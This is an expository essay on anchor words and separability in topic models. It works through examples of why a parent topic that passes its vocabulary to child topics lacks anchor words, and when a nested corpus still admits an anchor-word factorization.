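# Anchor words and separability when topics are nested

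## Topic models, anchor words and what they make possible

A topic model is a statistical model of a collection of documents that treats each document as a mixture of a few topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Researchers use topic models to explore archives that nobody has time to read or label, so they have to infer both the topics and the mixtures from word counts alone. Some methods come with a proof that they find the right topics, and one family of these proofs assumes that every topic has at least one word that occurs in no other topic. This assumption looks harmless for sport and finance, but less safe for fruit and apples, because writing about apples uses most of the vocabulary of writing about fruit.

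### The model

Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, give the standard form of the topic model, which they credit to Hofmann. The model uses only how often each word occurs, not word order. The topic matrix A has one row per word and one column per topic, and each column holds that topic's word probabilities. The weight matrix W has one row per topic and one column per document, and each column holds the topics' shares in that document. Their product, P = AW, gives the probability of each word in each document.

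Here is an invented case with three words, two topics and three documents. Document 1 is 75% sport and 25% finance, document 2 is an even split, and document 3 is 25% sport and 75% finance.

| Word | Sport (A) | Finance (A) | Document 1 (P) | Document 2 (P) | Document 3 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Nasdaq | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| points | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

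The entry for "points" in document 1, for example, is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35.

Nobody observes P directly. A real document is a short random sample from its column of P, and the sample is usually tiny compared with the vocabulary. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) uses a collection of New York Times articles that has a vocabulary of 14,943 words and averages 298 words per article. Sampling noise is therefore a serious practical problem, but a more basic problem would remain even if we knew P exactly.

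### Why P does not settle the topics

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, state the trouble in one line. Take any invertible matrix Q with as many rows and columns as there are topics. Then

P = AW = (AQ)(Q⁻¹W),

and the pair AQ and Q⁻¹W reproduces the documents exactly as well as A and W do. Probabilities cannot be negative, which eliminates many choices of Q. It does not eliminate enough of them.

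In the table above, we can replace "sport" with a blend of 75% sport and 25% finance, and "finance" with the opposite blend. The new topics are identical to the columns for documents 1 and 3. Document 1 now consists entirely of the first blend, document 3 entirely of the second, and document 2 is still an even split. Every number is a valid probability, and P is unchanged. Milder blends also work, so infinitely many pairs of topics produce the same P, and we cannot tell from P which pair generated the data.

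Donoho and Stodden explained where this slack comes from in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). If each document is a point in space, a factorization is a cone, with one edge per topic, that contains all the points and stays inside the region where no coordinate is negative. When every entry of P is strictly positive, as in the table, no point touches the boundary of that region. The edges of the cone can then move a little, and each new position gives another set of topics, so the factorization can be unique only if some entries of P are zero.

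Non-uniqueness matters to anyone who interprets the topics of a fitted model. Fu and colleagues reproduce a comparison on 1,683 news articles in which latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA, the best-known topic model) spread the words of the 1998 White House scandal over several of its five topics, while a method built to guarantee a unique answer kept them together. This is only one corpus, and LDA might have blended the stories for reasons other than non-uniqueness, but the algebra would lead one to expect blended topics.

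The other obstacle is computation. Vavasis proved that nonnegative matrix factorization, the general problem of splitting a nonnegative matrix into two nonnegative factors of a given size, is NP-hard. In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) gave an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of topics r is fixed. They also showed that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no exact algorithm can bring the exponent in the running time much below r, which makes exact factorization with a hundred topics infeasible in the worst case.

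### Anchor words

An anchor word is a word with positive probability in exactly one topic. A topic matrix is separable if every topic has at least one anchor word. For example, "soccer" anchors sport and "Nasdaq" anchors finance, but "points" is not an anchor word because it has positive probability in both topics.

Requiring each topic to have an anchor word rules out every factorization here except the original pair. In the blended factorization both topics give positive probability to all three words, so neither has an anchor. If only one of the two topics is a blend, it contains the other topic's anchor word, and the other topic loses its anchor. Ke and colleagues state more generally that the model has a unique solution if each topic has an anchor word and the weight matrix has full rank, meaning roughly that no topic's shares across the documents are a fixed combination of the other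 topics' shares. The solution is unique only among factorizations that have anchor words, so someone who does not require anchors can still end up with a blended one.

An anchor word can be rare. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), who brought the condition to topic modelling in *Learning Topic Models*, point out that a typical document may well contain no anchor word. But when "soccer" does occur, sport must be part of the mixture. The number of documents that their guarantee requires grows with 1/p⁶, where p is the least probability that an anchor word has in its own topic, so halving p multiplies that term by 64. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer documents may be enough in practice, but the theorem is of little use for a topic whose only anchor word is very rare unless the corpus is very large.

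### From pure pixels to topics

The separability condition was used in hyperspectral imaging before it was applied to text. In this field, a remote sensor records every pixel of a scene at many wavelengths, and one pixel often covers several materials. "Unmixing" the image means recovering the spectrum of each material and that material's share of each pixel, which is again the P = AW problem. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2012) describes the usual simplifying assumption, that each material has at least one pure pixel containing only that material. The unknown spectra are then already in the data, and fast algorithms can find them as the corners of a cloud of points. Ding and colleagues trace the idea to this literature. Donoho and Stodden later named the condition "separability", but according to Fu and colleagues, imaging researchers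 had relied on it well before then.

If materials correspond to topics and pixels to documents, a pure pixel corresponds to a pure document, one that contains a single topic. An anchor word, which belongs to only one topic, satisfies the same condition with rows and columns exchanged. Transposing P swaps the two conditions, so the same mathematics applies to both, but the assumptions about the world are very different. Earlier provable methods required every document to have only one topic. Arora and colleagues argue that their assumption is weaker because it constrains only r of the n words in the dictionary and lets every document be a mixture.

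Donoho and Stodden considered black-and-white images built from parts, each of which can take several positions. They required the collection to contain every combination of positions, and each part in each position to have a pixel that nothing else switches on. Such a pixel corresponds to an anchor word, which only one topic uses. They proved that under these conditions the factorization is unique, up to the order and scale of the parts, whatever algorithm one uses to find it.

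Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on Swimmer, a collection they built of 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. The standard factorization code of the time recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. But the figure also has a torso, which is the same in every image and so violates the theory's conditions, and faint copies of it, which they call ghosts, appeared in several of the recovered limbs. They do not explain the cause, but it follows from how the images are built. Each image contains exactly one left-arm position, so a factorization that attaches the torso to all four left-arm positions reproduces the images perfectly, and so does one that attaches it to all four right-leg positions. The data therefore cannot determine where the torso belongs. Donoho and Stodden considered this a minor issue, but it matters for topics that share general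 vocabulary, because general words that never occur without more specific ones can end up in the specific topics.

They proved uniqueness but gave no algorithm. In 2011, Arora and colleagues gave one that runs in time polynomial in the size of the matrix and the number of topics, and needs only the separability half of the earlier conditions. The 2012 paper dealt with sampling noise. It replaces the table of words by documents with a table of how often pairs of words occur together, which averages over the whole corpus, so it can learn A from documents of constant length. It cannot in general recover W, because a short document does not contain enough information about its own mixture.

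### Words as points, anchor words as corners

All these algorithms rely on treating each word as a point. The row of P for a word gives the word's probability in each document. Dividing that row by its sum puts frequent and rare words on the same scale, and the resulting values are the point's coordinates, which describe how the word's use is spread over the documents.

The word "soccer" comes only from sport. Its probability in a document is 0.6 times the share of sport there, and dividing by the sum removes the factor of 0.6. The point for an anchor word is therefore its topic's normalized row of weights in W, which can be computed directly from the data. This point is (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) for "soccer" and (0.17, 0.33, 0.50) for "Nasdaq". The word "points" has the point (0.39, 0.33, 0.28), which is two thirds of the way along the line from "Nasdaq" to "soccer".

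With more topics, the line becomes a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on. The anchor words are the corners, and every word's point lies in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the anchor words' points. Ding and colleagues draw an example with six words and three topics. Two words that belong only to the first topic share one corner of a triangle, two that belong only to the second share another, and a single word is at the third. The sixth word, which all the topics have in common, falls inside. However, a topic does not produce a corner if its normalized weight row is an average of the other topics' rows.

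*A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) interprets a word's weight on a corner in these averages as the probability that an occurrence of the word came from that corner's topic. In the example, an occurrence of "points" came from sport with probability 2/3. Bayes' rule converts this into the probability of the word given the topic. Averaged over the three documents, "soccer" and "points" each have probability 0.3. Sport accounts for all 0.3 of "soccer" and 0.2 of "points", or 0.5 in total, so the probability of "points" within sport is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, as in the table. Once the corners are known, the same kind of arithmetic gives the whole topic matrix.

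### Topics inside topics

The usual argument for expecting anchor words in real text starts with the size of the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues note that a dictionary has thousands or tens of thousands of words while a typical model has 50 to 100 topics, which leaves plenty of candidates. They also say that the topics people fit to real data tend to have near-anchors. Their source for this in the 2011 paper is a personal communication from David Blei, one of the inventors of LDA. Ding and colleagues prove that if one draws the topics independently from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard prior, the topic matrix is approximately separable with probability approaching 1 as the vocabulary grows sufficiently faster than the number of topics.

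That theorem assumes that topics are drawn independently. Suppose a collection of food writing has a general topic, fruit, and two narrower ones, apple and banana. Call fruit the parent topic and the others its child topics. Fruit gives probability to "ripe", "juice" and "peel", and so do apple and banana, because people use those words when they write about either fruit. "Cider" may appear only in apple, and "plantain" only in banana. It is much harder to find a word that appears only in fruit, since any general word about fruit is likely to turn up in writing about particular fruits. A child topic that inherits its parent's vocabulary is not drawn independently, and enlarging the dictionary doesn't help if the child inherits the new words as well.

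Asking whether separability holds when topics are nested can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse. The first question is whether a given topic matrix, with fruit, apple and banana as its columns, has anchor words. The second is whether the corpus has some factorization with anchor words, even if its topics are not the ones a person would name. The third is whether an algorithm returns the topics one wanted. The sport and finance example shows that the first two questions differ, since the same P has one factorization with anchor words and infinitely many without. The third matters because any finite cloud of points has corners, whatever the topics behind it are. An algorithm that looks for corners will find some and report them as anchor words, and its output alone may not show that the separability assumption has failed.

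### Features in language models

A similar problem arises inside language models. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A common working hypothesis treats each activation as a sum of directions, each with its own strength and each corresponding to a feature of the input, such as being about fruit. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to find those directions from a large set of activations. It converts each activation into a list of non-negative strengths, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activation by adding up the matching directions scaled by those strengths. Each learned unit, with its direction, is called a latent. Training penalizes the rebuilding error and, in the basic version, the sum of the strengths. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive this training objective from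 a topic model based on LDA, in which a document is a sum of small scaled directions instead of a collection of drawn words. The expected sum is a matrix of directions times a vector of topic shares, just as a column of P is A times a column of W. The derivation holds in the limit of very many very small contributions, and it gives an interpretation of the training objective, not a guarantee that training finds the true directions. An anchor word, which has zero probability in every topic but one, has no direct equivalent here, because directions can have negative entries and this topic model has no vocabulary. The closest equivalent is a kind of document, a pure example, meaning an input on which only one feature is active. Nesting makes pure examples hard to find too, because text about apples is also text about fruit.

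## Whether a parent topic can have a word of its own

A parent topic that passes its whole vocabulary down to its children has no anchor word. An anchor word must be absent from every topic except its own. Here each child gives positive probability to every word its parent uses, so none of the parent's words can be an anchor. This is a deduction from published definitions, not a published theorem about nested topics.

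A parent topic can lose all its anchor words even if no single child topic includes its whole vocabulary. In *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (2016), an anchor word must lie outside the union of the other topics' supports, where a topic's support is the set of words to which it gives positive probability. If apple's support includes "ripe" and banana's includes "juice", fruit can use neither word as an anchor.

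A leaf topic, meaning one without children, can still have an anchor word. Its inherited words can't be anchors, but it may also have words that no other topic uses. In a tree where every parent has two children, just under half of the topics are parents, and under full inheritance none of them has an anchor word.

Whether a word is an anchor also depends on how finely one divides the collection into topics. "Soccer", an example Arora and colleagues also use, can anchor sports only while sports is a single topic. If soccer has its own topic, the word will be common there, and sports will need a different anchor.

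In *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure*, Ding (2015) proves that a topic matrix is separable if and only if its topics are irreducible. Topics are irreducible if every weighted sum of them that is nonnegative for all words has only nonnegative weights. We can therefore rule out separability by subtracting a multiple of one topic from the others without making any entry negative. This is possible whenever a child contains a scaled-down copy of its parent. Ding's proof also implies that whenever separability fails, there is some topic with a scaled-down copy in the sum of the others, which is a loose form of inheritance.

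### Children that inherit a fixed share

The simplest case is proportional inheritance, where each child topic's word distribution is λ times its parent's plus (1−λ) times a distribution over its own words. The table shows a parent and two children with λ = 0.5. To keep the example small, "peel" belongs only to banana.

| Word | Fruit | Apple | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
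| ripe | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| cider | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| peel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Cider" is an anchor word for apple and "peel" for banana, but fruit has none, so the matrix is not separable even though it has full rank. Subtracting half of the fruit column from the apple column leaves 0.5 for "cider" and zero for every other word, which is the combination that Ding's result rules out. The fruit topic is not redundant, because any mixture of apple and banana includes "cider" or "peel".

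One might object that exact zeros are too much to ask. Ke and colleagues first describe an anchor word informally, as a word whose occurrence almost always indicates that its topic is under discussion. We can work out how close a parent's words come to this. Suppose the parent has C children, the collection uses all C + 1 topics equally often, and a word has probability a in the parent. Each child then gives the word probability λa, and by Bayes' rule an occurrence of the word comes from the parent with probability

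a / (a + Cλa) = 1 / (1 + Cλ).

In the example this score is 1/2, so when the word is "ripe", the source is as likely to be fruit as not. The value a cancels, so every inherited word, common or rare, has the same score.

For a deeper tree, suppose that every topic above the leaves has C children and that each child inherits a share λ from its own parent. A topic d levels below the root then gives a root word probability λᵈa, and there are Cᵈ such topics. With D levels below the root, a root word comes from the root with probability

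1 / (1 + Cλ + (Cλ)² + … + (Cλ)ᴰ).

| Children per topic (C) | Inherited share (λ) | 1 level below | 2 levels below | 3 levels below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 67% | 57% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 29% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 17% | 3% | 0.6% |

If the product Cλ is below 1, the probability that a parent word comes from the parent levels off at 1 − Cλ as the tree gets deeper. Otherwise, it falls towards zero. In a two-level tree, a parent word comes from the parent at least 95% of the time only if Cλ is at most 1/19. With ten children, each could then take only about 0.5% of its probability from the parent, so little that it would be odd to call them children.

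Assuming that topics are used equally often overstates how frequently a word comes from the parent topic. If 10% of the words in a collection come from fruit and 45% come from each of its two child topics, "ripe" comes from fruit only 18% of the time.

Ding uses a different test of near-exclusivity, which compares topics one at a time. A word is a near-anchor if its probability in each other topic is at most ε times its probability in its own, for some small ε. (Ding calls this tolerance λ, but here λ is the inherited share.) Under proportional inheritance, a parent word is a near-anchor whenever λ is at most ε, however many children there are. With λ = 0.01 and 100 children, every parent word is a near-anchor at a tolerance of 0.01, even though half of its occurrences come from the children. Ding singles out the case where ε is much smaller than one over the number of topics, which keeps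 the other topics' combined weight small.

How small ε has to be depends on what one wants to recover. Ding applies the same method to people's preferences, with hidden rankings in place of topics and choices between two items in place of words. His theorem for that model requires ε to be below 1/(8K²) for K rankings, and other factors reduce the limit further. With ten rankings, the limit is already below 0.13%, but the method tolerated larger values in his simulations. The error in the ten recovered rankings went to zero as data accumulated when ε was 0.01 or 0.05, and levelled off at a small positive value when ε was 0.20. However, recovering a ranking only requires getting the order of each pair right, which is easier than recovering a topic's word probabilities. An inherited share of 0.5 is also well above the simulated range.

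### A parent that averages its children

A parent topic can also inherit from its children. An editor might define fruit as everything found in writing about apples or bananas, so that the parent's word distribution is the average of its children's. If we keep the apple and banana columns from the table, the new fruit column has 0.25 for each of the four words.

Fruit still has no anchor word, and apple and banana have now lost theirs, because "cider" and "peel" also occur in fruit. The matrix has also lost rank, because the fruit column is half the apple column plus half the banana column. Deleting fruit from the list of topics restores the anchor words for apple and banana.

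When all topics are used equally, the near-exclusivity calculation gives every word a probability of 1/(1+C) of coming from the parent, because the children's probabilities for a word add up to C times the parent's. This is the earlier formula with λ = 1. A word that only one child uses comes from that child with probability C/(C+1), which is 2/3 in the example but 95% with 19 children. So when the parent is the average of its children, the children in a large family still have words that are nearly their own, but the parent never does.

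### A child drawn from a prior centred on its parent

Statistical models of topic hierarchies usually treat a child topic as a random variation on its parent, rather than copying a fixed share of the parent. *Summarizing topical content with word frequency and exclusivity* (Bischof and Airoldi, 2012) proposes such a model for collections that human editors have already sorted into a tree of categories. The logarithm of a word's rate of use in a child topic is normally distributed around the logarithm of its rate in the parent. The variance, τ², can differ from word to word.

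Every rate in this model is the exponential of a finite number, so it is positive. So no topic at any level, including the leaves, has an exact anchor word. Near-anchors are still possible if some rates fall far enough down the hierarchy, which depends on τ.

Bischof and Airoldi fitted the model to Reuters newswire stories with a vocabulary of 10,421 word stems. Suppose for illustration that τ is the same for all of these words, that a parent has two children, and that rates are proportional to word probabilities. A drop to 1% of the parent's rate is a fall of 4.6 in the logarithm. The expected number of words whose rates drop at least this far in both children is practically zero for τ = 1, about one for τ = 2 and about 40 for τ = 3. With five children and τ = 3, it is about 0.01. These figures are not estimates from the Reuters data, and they ignore the other branches of the tree, which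 could only reduce the counts. In the actual model, a parent's near-anchors would mostly be words with high variance.

Bischof and Airoldi do not need anchor words, because the editors' labels already identify the topics. They measure a word's exclusivity to a topic as its rate there divided by the sum of its rates over a set of comparison topics. If the children are very similar, this measure moves towards one over the number of topics in the set. For a set made up of the parent and its C children, under proportional inheritance, it is again 1/(1+Cλ). Bischof and Airoldi then rank words by a combination of exclusivity and frequency. A longer version, *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (Airoldi and Bischof, 2012), reports a randomized experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which such lists were more interpretable than lists of the most frequent words. Partial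 exclusivity can evidently be enough to describe a topic that someone has already labelled, but proofs that recover unlabelled topics from anchor words need much more exclusivity.

A hierarchy can also give parent and child the same support. In *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, Eshima and Mochihashi (2023) draw each child's word distribution from a Pitman–Yor process centred on its parent. This is equivalent to sampling infinitely many times from the parent's words and giving each sampled word a random share of the child's probability. The child can therefore contain only words that the parent contains, and because there are infinitely many samples, it contains all of them with probability 1. The root starts from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so every topic in the tree contains every word. "Cider" could be far more common in the topic apple than in its parent,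 fruit, but it would still have some probability in fruit.

Eshima and Mochihashi fitted topics to a collection of BBC News articles, and the word "said" is among the top words of topics at all three levels they display. They argue that a parent and child need some words in common to make sense as a pair, and they do not regard the overlap as a defect in itself.

### Nesting in the documents

Hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA), which David Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003, nests topics through the way documents use them. Each node of the tree is a topic with its own word distribution, drawn independently of its parent's. Each document follows one path from the root to a leaf and mixes the topics along it. A document about apples therefore uses both the fruit topic and the apple topic, so the apple topic doesn't need to repeat the general fruit vocabulary.

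In the running example, the fruit topic could assign probability 0.5 each to "fruit" and "ripe", while apple consists entirely of "cider" and banana entirely of "peel". A document that draws half its words from fruit and half from apple then has the same word probabilities as the full apple topic in the earlier table. The text is unchanged, but all three topics now have anchor words. The hierarchy is now in the weight matrix W instead of the topic matrix A, because every document that uses apple also uses fruit.

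With Dirichlet draws the anchors would be approximate, since such draws have no exact zeros. Eshima and Mochihashi provide some indirect evidence that parents in fitted trees keep words of their own. They measured how often a parent's top words reappear among the top words of its children. On the BBC articles, the overlap was 0.03 for hLDA and 0.28 for their own model with the same three-level limit. (They refer to hLDA by its prior, the nested Chinese restaurant process.) But the hLDA fit produced 517 topics from 2,225 articles, so many must have been tiny. Top-word overlap also leaves out the many smaller probabilities that decide whether a word is exclusive. The result is consistent with hLDA parents having near-anchors but doesn't establish that they do.

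### Why most large topic matrices have near-anchors

*Most large topic models are approximately separable* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) also assumes independent draws in its theorem that a large enough vocabulary almost guarantees near-anchors. Ding's thesis gives the proof, which is short enough to follow step by step.

The theorem considers K topics over W words, each drawn independently from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with a parameter β₀ below 1. One can make such a draw by filling a W × K table with independent gamma-distributed random numbers and then dividing each column by its sum. The argument is as follows:

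1. In any one row of the table, there is some probability p₁ that the number for a given topic exceeds all the others by the required factor. This probability may be small, but it is positive and does not depend on W.
2. The rows are independent, so the probability that no word does this for the given topic is (1−p₁)ᵂ, which is at most exp(−Wp₁).
3. Adding this up over the K topics gives a probability of at most K·exp(−Wp₁) that some topic has no such word.
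4. In a large vocabulary, the column sums are close to one another, so dividing by them changes the ratios only slightly. The exceptions add a term K·c₁·exp(−c₂Wβ₀), where c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The probability of approximate separability is therefore at least

1 − K·c₁·exp(−c₂Wβ₀) − K·exp(−Wp₁),

which approaches 1 as W grows with K fixed.

Ding also checked the claim by simulation, using the dimensions of well-known text collections, β₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01. With 12,419 words and 50 topics, the size of a collection of NIPS conference papers, all 1,000 random matrices were approximately separable. With 102,660 words and 100 topics, the size of a New York Times collection, 99.6% were. A β₀ this small makes approximate separability much more likely, because a word's weights in different topics then tend to differ by many orders of magnitude. However, the simulated matrices match the real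 collections only in size, and their entries are drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, so the results apply to the prior and not to the topics of actual conference papers or newspapers.

The first step fails under proportional inheritance, because a child's probability for a word is always at least λ times the parent's. If λ is larger than ε, the probability p₁ for the parent is exactly zero. Then (1−p₁)ᵂ equals 1 for every W, so having more words does not make the parent any more likely to have a near-anchor.

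A large vocabulary can still give every leaf a near-anchor while giving its parent none. Suppose each child topic mixes its parent's vocabulary with its own in proportions λ and 1−λ, and all these vocabularies are independent Dirichlet draws. The theorem applies to the draws before they are mixed. If a word is a near-anchor for apple's own vocabulary with tolerance ε, it is also a near-anchor for the full apple topic with tolerance at most ε/(1−λ), which is 2ε when λ = 0.5.

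Arora and colleagues and Ding and colleagues mention near-anchors in fitted topics, but these don't settle whether real parent topics have any. Standard topic models such as LDA have no hierarchy, and with a small β₀ their prior favours topics with few words in common. Fitted topics may therefore look more separable than the subjects people were writing about. The problem is clearer in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025), which imposes anchor words as a constraint when fitting the topic matrix, so its fitted topics will have anchors whether or not the underlying subjects are nested.

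Topics can share many keywords and still be separable, because separability fails only if some topic shares every one of its words. Sport and finance, for example, can share "points" and hundreds of other words and still have "soccer" and "Nasdaq" as anchors. Chen, He and colleagues therefore go too far in *Learning Topic Models: Identifiability and Finite-Sample Analysis* (2021) when they write that topics in practice are commonly correlated and share keywords, and are therefore not separable. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) more specifically says that the assumption may matter in collections where topics overlap heavily and the vocabulary is generic, such as high-school English essays. The same is probably true of writing about a general subject and its subdivisions, at least when authors avoid technical terms.

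### A word that no child takes over

Full inheritance is a strong assumption, and the exclusion argument fails if there is a single exception. Suppose the fruit topic gives probability 0.4 to "fruit", 0.4 to "ripe" and 0.2 to "pomology", the study of fruit growing. Apple and banana still inherit "fruit" and "ripe" as in the table, but neither uses "pomology". All three topics now have an anchor word, even though half of each child's probability still goes to words it shares with the parent.

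The exception has to hold for every child at once, which gets harder as the number of children grows. If a parent has 200 words and each child leaves out each word independently with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one parent word is missing from every child is 99.8% with five children, 18% with ten, and about 0.02% with twenty.

Assuming that child topics omit words independently may be too pessimistic. People who write about apples probably leave out many of the same general words as people who write about bananas, such as words for comparing or classifying fruits, so it is more likely that all the children omit the same word. But an exact zero is easily lost. If writing about apple breeding regularly uses "pomology", the word has a positive probability in apple and is at best a near-anchor for fruit.

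The word also has to be common enough to be useful. If the only word that no child topic inherits has probability 0.001 in the parent instead of 0.1, the 1/p⁶ term in the 2012 guarantee of Arora and colleagues grows by a factor of 10¹², and the number of documents required grows with it. The words that child topics don't inherit may well be rare, since the common words of a general subject are the hardest to avoid when writing about any part of it.

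## When a nested corpus still has an anchor-word factorization

A parent topic can lack an anchor word even when the documents it helped generate have a factorization in which every topic has one. Under proportional inheritance, we can find such a factorization by reassigning the inherited words from the child topics to the parent.

### Returning inherited words to the parent

The apple and banana topics in the proportional example are full child topics, meaning they include the vocabulary they inherit from fruit. Removing that vocabulary and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives a remainder topic. Apple's remainder topic consists entirely of "cider", and banana's entirely of "peel".

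Let A′ be the topic matrix with fruit and the two full child topics as its columns, and let A be the matrix with fruit and the two remainder topics. Each full child topic is λ times fruit plus (1−λ) times its own remainder, so A′ = AT, where T is this table:

| | Fruit | Full apple | Full banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1 | λ | λ |
| Remainder apple | 0 | 1−λ | 0 |
| Remainder banana | 0 | 0 | 1−λ |

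If W′ holds the documents' shares of the nested topics, then

P = A′W′ = (AT)W′ = A(TW′).

TW′ is a valid weight matrix for the new topics. Its entries are nonnegative, and its columns sum to 1 because the columns of T do. T is invertible whenever λ is below 1, so TW′ has full rank if W′ does.

Take λ = 0.5 and a document that is 20% fruit, 60% apple and 20% banana.

| Topic | Share with full child topics | Share with remainder topics |
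|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Apple | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Banana | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

Both descriptions give "fruit", "ripe" and "cider" probability 0.3 each and "peel" probability 0.1. But the second description has anchor words for all three topics, since "fruit" and "ripe" now occur only in the fruit topic. This follows from elementary algebra rather than a published theorem about nested topics, although there is an analogous theorem for skills that require other skills.

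The same method works for deeper trees. Suppose apple has a child topic about Bramleys, a variety of cooking apple, and every topic below fruit inherits half of its probability from its parent. The full Bramley topic is then 50% its own words, 25% apple's own words and 25% fruit. A document entirely about Bramleys becomes a mixture of three remainder topics in those proportions. Each topic needs at least one word of its own that no other topic introduces.

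Documents may still have a factorization with anchor words even where Chen and colleagues are right that topics with shared keywords are not separable, as with fruit, full apple and full banana.

The two descriptions fit the text equally well, but their shares measure different things. A reader would probably say that 60% of the document is about apples, while the remainder topics give 30%, which is the share of words specific to apples. The difference can change which child topic appears larger. If apple takes 80% of its probability from fruit and banana takes only 20%, nested shares of 0.2 for fruit, 0.6 for apple and 0.2 for banana become 0.72, 0.12 and 0.16, so apple drops from three times banana's share to less than banana's. Anyone comparing topics by their shares therefore has to know which kind of topic the shares refer to.

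### Going back to full child topics

We can always replace full child topics with remainder topics, but the reverse is only sometimes possible. Inverting T divides each child's share by (1−λ) and takes the extra probability away from the parent, whose share becomes

parent's share − λ/(1−λ) × (total share of the children).

This value must not be negative, so the parent's share must be at least λ/(1−λ) times the children's total in every document. With λ = 0.5, the parent's share must be at least the children's total. The document above meets this condition because the parent's share is 0.6 and the children's total is 0.4, and the formula gives the original fruit share of 0.2.

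Now take a document with remainder shares of 0.4 for fruit, 0.4 for apple and 0.2 for banana. Converting these to full child topics gives apple 0.8, banana 0.4 and fruit −0.2, but a share can't be negative. The conversion fails because any mixture of fruit and its full child topics takes at least half of its words from the fruit vocabulary, and "fruit" and "ripe" make up only 40% of this document. One such document rules out λ = 0.5 for the whole corpus.

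Even when the conversion works, the documents do not determine λ. The shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are compatible with λ = 0.5, but also with λ = 0.25, which gives about 0.47 for fruit, 0.40 for apple and 0.13 for banana. If every document is about fruit in some way, any λ up to the smallest fruit share in the corpus fits the documents. The anchor-word factorization corresponds to λ = 0, where the children inherit nothing. We therefore can't determine from the word probabilities alone how much vocabulary a child inherits, or whether it inherits any.

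### Children that change the proportions

This argument relies on every child using the parent's words in the parent's proportions. Suppose apple and banana still take half their probability from fruit's vocabulary, but apple favours the word "fruit" and banana favours "ripe".

| Word | Fruit | Apple | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ripe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cider | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
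| peel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

No factorization with three topics and anchor words exists for a corpus generated by these topics. To see why, imagine three documents, each devoted to a single topic. Dividing each row of the table by its sum gives the words' points:

- "fruit" is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2);
- "ripe" is at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3);
- "cider" is at (0, 1, 0);
- "peel" is at (0, 0, 1).

None of these points is an average of the others. For instance, an average that matches the first coordinate of "fruit" would have to put all its weight on "ripe", which is at a different point. So there are four corners, but three anchor words can account for only three. Documents that mix the topics would move the points without changing the number of corners, as long as the weight matrix has full rank. Under proportional inheritance, "fruit" and "ripe" share the point (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so there are only three corners.

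Changed proportions do not always rule out anchor words. If apple has the probabilities in this table but banana goes back to 0.25 for both "fruit" and "ripe", an anchor-word factorization exists again. Subtracting 0.4 times the fruit topic from apple removes "ripe", and rescaling then gives apple a probability of 1/6 for "fruit" and 5/6 for "cider". Removing the inherited half of banana leaves only "peel". "Ripe" is now an anchor word for fruit, although it originally had nonzero probability in both apple and banana.

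This generalizes to a parent with any number of children, if each child has a word of its own and there are no other topics. For each of the parent's words, each child has a ratio, which is the word's probability in the child divided by its probability in the parent. An anchor-word factorization exists exactly when a single parent word has the lowest ratio in every child. Subtracting just enough of the parent from each child to remove that word then makes it an anchor for the parent. In the table, the lowest ratio belongs to "ripe" in apple and to "fruit" in banana, so the condition fails. An exact anchor word is the special case in which the lowest ratio is zero in every child. Like the change of variables, this rule is a short deduction rather than a published result about hierarchies.

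The rule is much weaker than requiring a word that no child uses, but it's still hard to satisfy. If the parent has 200 words and each child's lowest ratio is equally likely to fall on any of them, independently of the other children, then two children share a lowest-ratio word with probability 1/200, and three with probability 1/40,000. As with omitted words, assuming independence is probably too pessimistic.

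The lack of an exact anchor-word factorization can also be unimportant in practice. If apple gave "fruit" 0.26 and "ripe" 0.24, and banana did the opposite, there would still be four corners, but two of them would be very close together. Treating them as one would change each document's word probabilities only slightly. *Factoring nonnegative matrices with linear programs* (Bittorf, Recht and colleagues, 2012) notes that, for data in general, a matrix without a separable factorization may be close to a matrix with one.

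### A criterion for any corpus

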